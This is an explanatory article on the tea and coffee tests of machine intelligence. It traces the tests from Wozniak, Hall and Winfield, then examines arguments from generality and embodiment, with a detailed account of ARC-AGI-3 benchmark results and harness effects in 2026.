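# Making a cup of tea as a test of human-level AI: the arguments from embodiment and generality, and their use in forecasting

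## The tea and coffee tests and where they came from

The tea test is a proposed test of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine must enter a home it has never seen, find what it needs there and make a hot drink without physical help. Many writers use coffee instead and call it the coffee test, or the Wozniak test, after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose remark in an interview gave rise to it. The roboticist Alan Winfield prefers tea. The versions have different rules, sometimes in ways that matter, but they are similar enough to share one name.

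People propose such tests as a way to tell whether a machine has become as capable as a human being. Computers became excellent at chess, which had once seemed a good test, while remaining useless at nearly everything else. Some researchers thought that making tea or coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be a better test. Forecasters have also taken it up, and some argue that if no robot can make tea in an unfamiliar house, human-level AI must still be a fair way off.

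### Wozniak's prediction

In July 2007 the magazine *PC World* ran an interview with Wozniak about the future of computing. A few days later, Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quoted it at length. When asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, Wozniak said that it was, very slowly, and that each robot would do one thing well. He added, "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never."

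Wozniak's reason was the amount of learning behind the task. A person spends ten or twenty years learning what it takes to make coffee, he said, and a computer that did it the same way would need the same education. It would have to walk to a house using some kind of vision system, open the door properly, take a wrong turn, come back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. He thought that nobody could program all this and that a machine would have to learn it, partly by watching people make coffee.

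In the version told by J. Storrs Hall, the scientist and author who later turned the remark into a test, Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the interview, the prediction itself does not include the unfamiliar house. Only the list of steps implies it, because the robot goes the wrong way and has to make guesses about the machine. Hall's reading is fair, since a robot that knew the house would do neither, and it makes a much better test. Engineers could refute the literal prediction without building anything very clever, by bolting an arm to a counter and always putting the cup and the coffee in the same place.

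The Charcoal Design blogger was unimpressed by Wozniak's argument. He replied that people spend most of Wozniak's ten or twenty years learning to walk and find their way around, and that a visitor to a new house finds the kitchen in seconds. He argued that a robot need not repeat a human childhood if its programmers can work out how walking is done and install the result. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, never had to learn chess because its programmers did the learning. The blogger granted that a robot able to fetch beans from a cupboard and make coffee from scratch was well beyond the technology of 2007. But he expected engineers to build machines that could find their way around as well as a dog does without solving what he called the really tricky problem of genuine AI. If he was right, a coffee-making robot would be rather weaker evidence of general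 intelligence than its admirers suppose.

Wozniak has not always sounded so certain. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged some entrepreneur to create a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup. He suggested it as a goal for a 15-year-old inventor, which is hard to reconcile with "never".

### Hall's protocol

Hall wrote the full test for the AGI Roadmap Workshop, held at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term the AI researcher Ben Goertzel helped popularise for the field's original goal of building a machine with the broad abilities of a person. Goertzel organised the workshop with the computer scientist Itamar Arel to find milestones by which researchers could judge their progress.

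The participants began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do and that no hand-coded program could. One existing candidate was the Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. Hall's post for the Foresight Institute, *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written the week after the workshop, gives two common complaints about the test: that it sets the bar too high, and that it tests the wrong thing, because the machine has to fool a judge as well as be intelligent. The test Hall proposed does not involve deception.

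A robot stands at the door of a typical house or apartment. It must find the bell or knocker, or knock on the door. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself and enters when invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team running it, and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot must then find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and must ask how the householder takes coffee because it has no other way to find out. Nobody may physically help it.

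The rules make the test harder than it first seems. A householder with no tie to the team will not have tidied the kitchen to suit the robot, and will not know which phrases the robot handles best. The robot is allowed to ask questions, but the householder may answer with a wave of the arm and "the coffee's in that cabinet over there" (Hall's example), and then the robot has to see where the arm is pointing. Serving the coffee in another room means carrying a full cup through a house the robot first entered a few minutes earlier. Hall set no time limit or number of homes, and he wrote no rule about a person steering the robot from a distance.

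He used a ten-year-old child as the standard. He wrote that most children that age can make coffee reliably with a little experience, and guessed that after a week of being shown how and practising in a variety of homes, a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of houses. He cited no trial with children. He also thought the task was a good measure of generality because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn household chores in general.

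Three years later, Hall and eleven co-authors published the workshop's results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), which reprinted the protocol with small changes. One change added the word "local", so that the robot must now locate local supplies and equipment. This seems to rule out a robot with a coffee-maker built into its chest, which Hall had admitted would be far cheaper than teaching a robot to use other people's.

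The 2012 paper also breaks the test into smaller tasks. When the householder gestures towards the kitchen, the robot must know whether this means "go that way" or "follow me". It must cross the house without colliding with people, walls, furniture or pets. It has to respond properly if it has knocked at the wrong door, nobody is at home, or the householder does not want it inside. It must also manage with incomplete equipment, for example by recognising that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not. It might work this out by simulating the physics, or by having watched enough coffee-making to notice the pattern.

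It is less clear how much a pass was supposed to prove, because the two publications describe the task differently. In 2009 Hall called it a "pons asinorum for embodied AGI". The phrase is Latin for "bridge of asses", an old name for an early theorem in Euclid at which weak students got stuck. Students had to get past it to go further in geometry, but doing so did not make them geometers. In 2012 Adams and colleagues called the same task a "Turing test equivalent" for embodied AGI, which suggests that a robot able to pass would more or less qualify as one. Yet their map of the field shows it as one of several milestones before human-level AGI, along with learning to play unfamiliar video games and getting through a preschool. People who cite the test now do not always say whether they treat a pass as a minimum requirement for embodied AGI or as a sign that a robot has more or less reached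 it.

### The short coffee test

The test then spread in a much shorter form, usually under Wozniak's name. A machine must enter an average American home and figure out how to make coffee. Once inside, it has to track down the coffee-maker, some coffee and a mug, pour in the water and press the right buttons. (Wozniak made a prediction. The test was Hall's.)

This version omits the householder, so the robot no longer has to knock, explain itself, ask questions, follow a pointing finger, make the coffee to someone's taste or carry it to another room. That removes most of the test's demands on language and manners. This version also omits the rule that the home must belong to someone unconnected with the team and the explicit ban on physical help. The robot must still find things in an unfamiliar home.

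The short form also adds a machine with buttons. Hall's robot had to cope with whatever the household owned, but a robot that drops a capsule into a slot and presses a switch could pass the short version without being able to understand "just half a cup, please". The wording varies on this point too. The Queensland Brain Institute, at the University of Queensland, summarizes the test as whether a robot can go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, but the steps it lists include picking a spoon out of a drawer and holding a kettle under the tap until it contains the right amount of water. These steps require much more dexterity than pressing a button, so it helps to know which version someone means when they claim that a robot has passed "the coffee test".

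### Winfield's cup of tea

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, is sceptical of early dates for human-level machines and has argued that robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029. He used tea-making as an example in a keynote at the York Festival of Ideas in June 2018, and his write-up appears on Robohub as *What is artificial intelligence?* (2018). He said that thinking includes both conscious reflection and the largely unconscious thinking that goes into making a pot of tea. In his account, the unconscious kind had turned out to be very difficult to reproduce in a machine and the conscious kind easy, the opposite of what people expected when AI began sixty years earlier. Computers had played expert chess for over twenty years, but nobody could yet build a robot to go into your kitchen and make you a cup of tea.

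*The Thinking Robot*, a summary of a talk he gave in Bath that April, published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives a reason. A game's environment is well defined by its rules, and a computer with enough power can, if all else fails, solve the game by evaluating every possible move. A kitchen is poorly defined and variable, particularly someone else's.

Winfield's version is a remark rather than a protocol, and it doesn't mention a householder or a rule about help. According to *Tea-Making Robots*, a web page by the equipment vendor Indramat US, he did say that the robot must find the kettle, fill it, find a tea bag, pour on the boiling water, let the tea brew and carry the cup to whoever wanted it. The page quotes him as calling chess programs narrow, "single function" AI and saying that making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen takes a wider set of skills "that we lump together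 as 'common sense'".

In May 2018, The Next Web published a longer list of the same sort to show how explicitly one had to instruct a computer. It runs from walking to the kitchen and opening the cabinet to putting the lid back on the milk and letting the cup stand for a minute. But it leaves out the hard part, which is that a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out which cabinet to open.

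### The vocabulary

Arguments about the test use the term *narrow AI* for a system that is competent at one kind of task and cannot carry its skill over to others. The usual example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess but, as Adams and colleagues point out, could not have applied that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by people. A program that recognises every kettle on the market but cannot fill an empty one would be narrow in the same way.

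*Generality* is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including ones that nobody built or trained the system for. Lucy Cheke, writing for the OECD, gives the example of grandmasters at a world chess championship, who are also expected to make a coffee, find the bathroom and work the lights in their hotel rooms, all while remaining chess experts. Generality comes in degrees. For example, someone who has only used electric kettles shows a modest amount of it if they look for the stove when they first see an old whistling kettle.

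*Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts on the physical world. In *The Thinking Robot*, Winfield describes embodied intelligence as the kind that humans, other animals and robots have, and treats it as slightly separate from AI itself. A robot that lifts a kettle and detects from its weight that there is water inside has embodiment, which a chatbot lacks even if it gives perfect instructions for making tea.

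An *unstructured environment* is a place that nobody has arranged for the machine, which has no prior information about the layout or objects. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* draws the usual contrast between factories and production lines, where people control the surroundings tightly and robots do well, and places that change unpredictably, where robots struggle. A café counter with every cup in a numbered rack is structured, while a family kitchen where the tea bags are kept in a jar marked "flour" is unstructured. The rest of the house may be no easier, since another Robohub article lists stairs, narrow passages and high shelves as obstacles for robots on wheels.

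The *human-level threshold* is the point at which a machine matches people across a stated range of tasks. Whether a machine has reached it depends on the range chosen. Hall took his from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs a machine can do acceptably. In Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, Hall notes that one job on Nilsson's sample list, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", includes the Wozniak test. A robot that cannot make coffee in an unfamiliar house has not reached the threshold if it requires every job on that list, but might have if it requires only most of them. If the range covers only work done at a keyboard, the coffee test does not apply.

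The case for the test rests on two arguments. The argument from generality is that making a drink in a stranger's home requires so many different abilities at once, in a place nobody has prepared, that no narrow system could do it. The argument from embodiment is that the task also requires a body, and that a machine without one lacks something necessary for human-level intelligence.

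## Why success at games was a poor guide to general ability

The argument from generality owes much of its appeal to what happened when computers learned to play games. In premises, the games argument runs:

1. Early AI researchers expected a machine that mastered chess to be close to general intelligence.
2. Machines mastered chess, and later Go.
3. Those machines could do nothing else.
4. So mastery of a game is weak evidence of generality.

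The four lines above do not show that success in a stranger's kitchen would be much stronger evidence of general ability, though admirers of the tea test often claim this. Chess might have failed as a test because it needs no body, because its rules are so tidy, or because engineers could prepare for it endlessly. Each of these explanations would be a reason to choose a different replacement.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

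In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Not everyone shared this view (Turing had already proposed conversation as the test), but it was reasonable. People who play chess well have to plan, concentrate, remember and learn from their mistakes, and they can use the same abilities elsewhere. It seemed to follow that a machine would need those abilities too.

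Deep Blue showed that a machine could excel at chess without general ability. It won its six-game match against Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that engineers and chess players had tuned by hand. A human chess player also has the other abilities of a human mind, but Deep Blue's engineers could build only the ones that chess needed.

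Go looked like a better test than chess, because it has roughly 10^172 legal positions against about 10^46 for chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring them. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, instead learned to judge positions by studying records of human games and then playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Winfield, in his Robohub write-up, considered calling AlphaGo the world's most advanced AI but decided against it because it could not do anything other than play Go.

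The third premise needs a qualification, because a method for learning games can be more general than the players it produces. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single program, starting from only the rules. But it trained a separate network for each game, over millions of games against itself, and the network that had learned chess could not play Go.

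By 2026 it was no longer true that every game-playing system could do little else. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its language model GPT-5.6 Sol has finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and has also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Success at games is still a poor guide to general ability, because an argument that GPT-5.6 Sol is general would rest on the range of things it does, and Pokémon is only one of them.

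### What makes a game tractable

Games have several features that help a machine, and a stranger's kitchen has almost none of them.

| Feature | Chess and Go | A stranger's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed, complete and short enough to write into a program | No complete list: lids stick, switches have faults, the milk may be off |
| State | Both players see the whole board | Most of what matters is behind cupboard doors or inside opaque jars |
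| Score | The rules settle who won | The drinker decides, and may like it weak |
| Practice | Millions of games, and losing costs nothing | One kettle at a time, and dropped cups stay broken |
| Time | The position stays as it is until someone moves | The water boils whether or not the robot is ready |

A program can look ahead because the fixed rules determine exactly what position follows each move. No machine could work through every possible game of chess, and Deep Blue searched only a tiny part of them. A learning program like AlphaZero can use the clear score to identify which of its games to imitate, and it can play as many practice games as it needs.

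Machines can cope with hidden information and real-time play, at least in games. In 2017 a program beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker, in which players cannot see each other's cards. By 2019 a program played StarCraft II, a real-time war game that hides much of the map, better than most human players. Chess, Go, poker and StarCraft II all have a clear score and allow as much practice as the engineers can pay for. That is some reason to suspect that practice contributed more to the programs' success than a fully visible board or turn-taking did.

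### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a different explanation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This is now known as Moravec's paradox. That same year, a computer beat a chess grandmaster in a regulation tournament for the first time. Winfield later made the same point by contrasting chess with making tea.

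Moravec used evolution to explain why computers could play chess well but were poor at perception and movement. Animals have been sensing and moving through their surroundings for a very long time, and natural selection has built that experience into large, old parts of the brain. He guessed that abstract thought was less than a hundred thousand years old. People therefore see and grasp things so well that they don't notice the effort, but they find chess hard because they are rather bad at it. How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Moravec expected robots to catch up with people at perception and movement as computers became more powerful.

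If he was right, a kitchen is a good place to test a machine, because making tea relies on the old abilities, which a board game hardly uses. His view would also explain why the researchers of the 1950s overrated chess, since they judged how hard a task was by how hard they found it.

One reason to be careful with the paradox, however, is that its examples are hand-picked. Chess is hard for people and easy for computers, and walking across a cluttered room is the reverse. But plenty of tasks are easy for both, such as telling whether a lamp is on, and others are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. To show a general pattern, someone would have to draw up a broad list of tasks before knowing how hard each one is for people or machines, and then rate each one for both.

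The distinction between reasoning and perception also does not always separate the tasks that were easy for computers from those that were hard. For decades computers could not answer simple questions about a children's story, which requires neither eyes nor limbs. They became good at chess early because the reasoning it requires is well defined, which most everyday reasoning is not.

The amount of training data available may also explain why machines have found some abilities harder than others. Computers came close to human performance at recognising faces once engineers had large collections of labelled photographs, although this is an old ability in evolutionary terms and so, on Moravec's account, should have been among the last they learned. Language models had an even larger supply of text. Nobody has a comparable record of how hard a hand presses on a milk carton, and a machine might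 be clumsy with cartons for that reason alone, however long ago the ability to handle objects evolved.

The dispute continues in much the same terms. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no robot could come close to "what an 8 year old can do with no prior training". He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while carmakers have billions of hours of driving data and still lack a car that can drive itself everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes some replies to him. One person pointed out that the 17-year-old had technically had 17 years of training, and another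 said that self-driving cars better than human drivers were already carrying passengers.

The remark about 17 years is a joke, but the problem it raises with the comparison is real. Wozniak made a similar point about the years of learning behind a cup of coffee, and Moravec's explanation goes back further, to the experience of the person's ancestors. An eight-year-old has "no prior training" only if neither of these counts. So when a child outperforms a robot in a kitchen, part of the difference may come from how well each learns and part from how much each started with, and there is no way to separate the two from the performance alone.

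### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from efficiency at acquiring new skills, and proposed to measure intelligence by the second. Skill is a poor measure on its own because a developer can raise it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more practice. Suppose two players reach the same standard at Go, one after five years of evenings at a club and the other after more games than the club could play in several centuries. The club player has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense, having needed far less experience to become equally skilled.

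On this view, chess and Go were poor guides to general ability because developers knew the task in advance and could train programs for it without limit, not because the programs lacked bodies. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives Go as a case where AI's claimed superhuman performance came through "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". This somewhat understates AlphaGo's ability, since it regularly had to judge positions that nobody had ever played. But it learned to do so through an enormous amount of practice at Go, and would have needed more if the rules had changed.

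Chollet's diagnosis leads to a testable prediction that Moravec's does not. If success at games was a poor guide because machines could practise them, then a game that nobody can practise for should be hard for machines, even one played on a screen with a few simple controls.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released such a test in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games, each on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. Official scores come from private games designed to differ from the 25 public ones.

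Like chess, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, but players aren't told the rules and can't practise the game being tested beforehand. As in chess, they see a clean grid, can take their time over each move, and don't need a body.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on first contact. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that an ordinary person could finish them all, although six or more of the ten solved many of the games.

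The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the middle human player among those who completed it (the third-best of five, for example). If the baseline is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above the human level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes more than five times as many has to stop. Later levels count for more, so a machine that matched the baseline on the easy first level of every five-level game, but finished no other levels, would score about 6.7% overall.

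At launch, no leading model came near even that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models also fell short of 0.50%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. These models could write working software and talk sensibly about almost anything, yet they failed at small puzzles that members of the public solved in about eight minutes. The puzzles required no physical dexterity, so a lack of it could not explain the failure. In the spring of 2026, Chollet's prediction seemed very well supported.

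The scores below reflect both the model and its harness, the software that determines what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

| Player | When (2026) | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | ARC Prize's standard | Public | 13.3% |
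| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | Private | 99.9% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | – | None | Public | 48% |

OpenAI's staff found that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly at first partly because the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, the score nearly tripled to 38.3%. The Decoder compared this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, which are easier.

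The same question applies to the two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the real one, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' objections that the adapter is proprietary. Those complaints are sensible if the aim is to rank companies. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept as long as developers report the settings and the cost.

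The higher score seems fairer, though, for judging whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A harness containing advice about particular games would spoil the result, and the foundation had found one before launch. Researchers had built it around three of the public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of another game and stayed at 0% on a third. The Provider Adapter contains no such advice. Even the lower score is well above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, who was playing easier games. Better memory settings cannot account for most of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and Astra 62.7% with the foundation's own minimal setup.

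Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines began to finish the games, and admits that it didn't. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100%, and that users had complained about its faults. Whichever harness produced that score, the September results had already shown that a machine could learn these games in about as few moves as people do.

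Counting only moves makes the machine look somewhat better than it is. The scoring rules don't count reasoning between moves, and the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The count also leaves out everything the model learned in training. Developers can generate huge numbers of puzzles in the style of a benchmark and train on the solutions, and the foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right colour code for those puzzles without being told it. The foundation reports no such sign for Astra, but only OpenAI knows how many small grid games the model had seen. If it had seen a great many, it had some of the practice that Chollet wanted to exclude.

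### Unfamiliar tasks or physical ones

One of Astra's runs shows how far machines have advanced since Deep Blue, whose engineers had to give it the rules of chess. Astra worked out the rules of a maze game for itself, then searched for a solution much as Deep Blue would have done. It played in a separate setup called PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run its own code. Astra wrote a program to solve mazes, added the rules of combat when it met guards, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

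Astra could succeed at the game because the rules fit into a short program. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world, which is one reason it does not claim that Astra is AGI. A kitchen would be much harder to describe in a program. The contents of the cupboards are hidden, a spill can't be undone, and the householder may not be able to say what a good cup of tea is until they taste one.

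The games argument strongly supports testing AI on unfamiliar tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaGo were weak evidence of generality because their makers knew exactly which game each would play. A robot that had rehearsed in one kitchen for a year would be weak evidence for the same reason, even though it has a body. A test on a screen can avoid this problem if its tasks are new enough, as ARC-AGI-3's were for about six months.

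The support for physical tasks is weaker. Astra's success suggests that novelty is not enough either, if the new task is as well defined as a puzzle game. Making tea in a stranger's kitchen is less well defined, but so is running a small shop by email, where the facts are incomplete, mistakes cost money and there is no agreed score. Moravec's paradox is the main reason to prefer making tea as the test, but it may turn out to describe which tasks happened to have good training data.

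Chess seemed to require general intelligence until IBM built a machine that could play it well without being generally intelligent. People now make the same claim about making tea in an unfamiliar house. They have to defend it by examining what the task requires, because chess's failure as a test doesn't show that making tea is a better one.

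## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Making tea takes hands. Whether that makes it a better test of general intelligence than a puzzle on a screen depends on what bodies have to do with intelligence. People who believe that intelligence needs a body may mean any of three things:

- *The constitutive claim.* Intelligence consists partly in bodily interaction with the world, so anything without a body lacks part of what intelligence is.
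- *The developmental claim.* A mind has to form through a body, although once formed it could do without one.
- *The evidential claim.* Physical competence is good evidence of intelligence, but a system could be intelligent without it.

The three claims have different consequences for a chatbot. If the constitutive claim is right, a chatbot can never be generally intelligent. If the developmental claim is right, it might be, if its makers could give it whatever growing up with a body provides. If only the evidential claim is right, making tea in a stranger's kitchen is evidence that a robot is intelligent, but a chatbot's inability to make tea is no reason to think it unintelligent.

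The claim that intelligence requires a body is easily confused with the claim that robots are the surest way to achieve it. The Queensland Brain Institute asks whether an AI without a body could ever be as intelligent as a human, and then reports that some scientists consider robots the surest way to create truly intelligent machines. Someone could agree with those scientists and still expect a chatbot to match human intelligence eventually.

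### Thinking with the body

In 1990 the usual view in AI was that intelligence operates on symbols. A robot's cameras would supply a list of named objects and their positions, a reasoning program would work out a plan from the list, and the motors would carry it out. The reasoning program would run just as well without cameras or motors if someone typed in the list. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disagreed. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and motors. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that has to find a cup can look for it, and what it sees will be more up to date than any map of the kitchen in its memory.

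One of the group's robots, Herbert, wandered around the offices at MIT taking empty soda cans from people's desks. The parts of its program that produced its behaviour did not communicate with each other internally. One part drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's own program monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, it took the can and carried on. Herbert's program contained no plan for fetching a can. The plan, if there was one, lay in how the program, the wheels, the arm and the desk affected each other.

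In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard (2007) extend this idea to thought. They argue that the body both constrains thought and makes it possible, and that the kinds of thoughts people can have depend on the shape and materials of their bodies. The case is clearest for walking. A leg swings from the hip partly like a pendulum, so the brain doesn't have to control the whole movement. They also deny that a six-legged insect needs a central program to coordinate its legs, and Brooks's group had built a six-legged robot that crossed rough ground without one.

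There is some evidence that reasoning also works like this, though it is harder to show. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes a study of the video game Tetris, in which players have to fit falling shapes together. Experienced players turn a shape on the screen to see how it would look, rather than only imagining it, and solve the problem faster that way. Cooks likewise learn where to look on a counter full of ingredients, so they don't have to remember where everything is.

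The argument for the constitutive claim needs three premises. First, the brain, body and surroundings, interacting in a loop, solve some problems that none of them could solve alone. Second, solving such problems is much of what people mean by intelligence, including abstract thought. Third, only a body could play the body's part in the loop.

Herbert and the Tetris players support the first premise well but the third less well, because a Tetris player turns the shapes by pressing a button, which a program could also do. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, makes this point more generally. It accepts for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that robots are either necessary or sufficient for this, and proposes operating systems and databases as environments instead. That proposal looks better now than it did then,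 because a language model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, using the computer as its own best model much as Herbert used the desk. So the argument seems to show that an intelligent system needs surroundings it can act on and get results from, but these need not be physical in the ordinary sense.

The second premise depends partly on how broadly one uses the word "intelligence". Winfield uses it very broadly. In the Robohub write-up of his keynote, he rejected the idea of a single scale running from cockroach to crocodile to cat to human. He proposed four kinds of intelligence instead:

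- *morphological*, which comes from the form of the body
- *swarm*, which many simple individuals show together, as ants do
- *individual*, which one animal or machine shows in its own responses and learning
- *social*, which involves dealing with others and learning from them

He drew these as the four axes of a graph and placed animals and robots on it very approximately. Animals typically have three of the four kinds, and sometimes all four. Robots generally have two, which he thinks is why they are so unintelligent.

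Winfield's Solarbot behaves as if it were intelligent, although it has no brain. Each of its two solar panels is connected directly to the wheel on the opposite side, which is enough for it to move towards light and find its way around obstacles. If this counts as intelligence, a chatbot lacks a kind of intelligence that Solarbot has. But that follows from the choice of categories, and it doesn't help predict what the chatbot will be unable to do, apart from move. A general intelligence also doesn't have to do well on all four axes. People would presumably score lower than ants on swarm intelligence, but they still count as generally intelligent.

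The main advocates also qualify their claims. Brooks called his hypothesis empirical. He wrote in 1991 that the way human minds are organised is by definition sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knows whether it is necessary. Pfeifer and Bongard describe embodiment as the idea that intelligence requires a body, but they call an embodied view mandatory only for research that tries to understand intelligence, not for research that tries to produce useful algorithms or robots. It is quite possible that understanding human intelligence requires studying the body, but that someone can build a different sort of intelligence without one.

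### Growing up in a body

Imagine learning a foreign language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Each definition leads to more unknown words, and the search goes round in circles unless the learner already knows what some of them refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. It is the basis of what is probably the best argument for the developmental claim:

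1. To understand words, a system must connect some of them to something other than more words.
2. It can make that connection only by sensing the things the words refer to and acting on them.
3. The connection lasts, so a system that has made it can lose its senses or limbs and still understand.

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, accepts that a machine would not have to use a body to hold a typed conversation, but he thinks it may need bodily abilities, even if only latent ones, to produce one. He finds it hard to imagine a machine talking coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it knew of them only by hearsay. He also notes that many species can move and handle things but lack language, and that he knows of none that has language without those abilities.

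Brooks also appealed to much the same evolutionary history that Moravec used to explain his paradox. He inferred from it that language and reason are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around in a changing environment and react to it. He considered the opposite reading, that evolution sped up because it had hit on symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a reasonable reply in 1990, but it leaves open how well a system might reason if it didn't have to control a robot.

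The order in which abilities evolved does not show that later ones require earlier ones. Engineers did not need to build submarines before cars, even though land animals evolved from fish.

More direct evidence comes from kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of them in a carousel in which one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walker controlled the changes in what it saw. The walkers learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a drop. The passengers didn't, but they soon improved once they could run about freely. This is good evidence that a kitten has to move to learn to guide its movements by sight, but much weaker evidence about thinking, because the tests were all tests of movement.

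In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks describes a 1948 paper in which Turing imagined replacing every part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He suggested instead seeing what could be done with a brain more or less without a body, and listed five fields for it: games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He had doubts about language learning, which he thought depended rather too much on sense organs and moving about.

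Turing also held that people learn largely from those around them, a process he called cultural search. Winfield's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014) makes a similar distinction, giving the link between body and mind as one reason for scepticism and the long, nurtured development from newborn to educated adult as another. The distinction matters for the developmental claim because children get a body and a culture together, so their abilities don't show which of the two they needed. A machine without a body can still get much of the culture from written text.

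### Physical skill as evidence of intelligence

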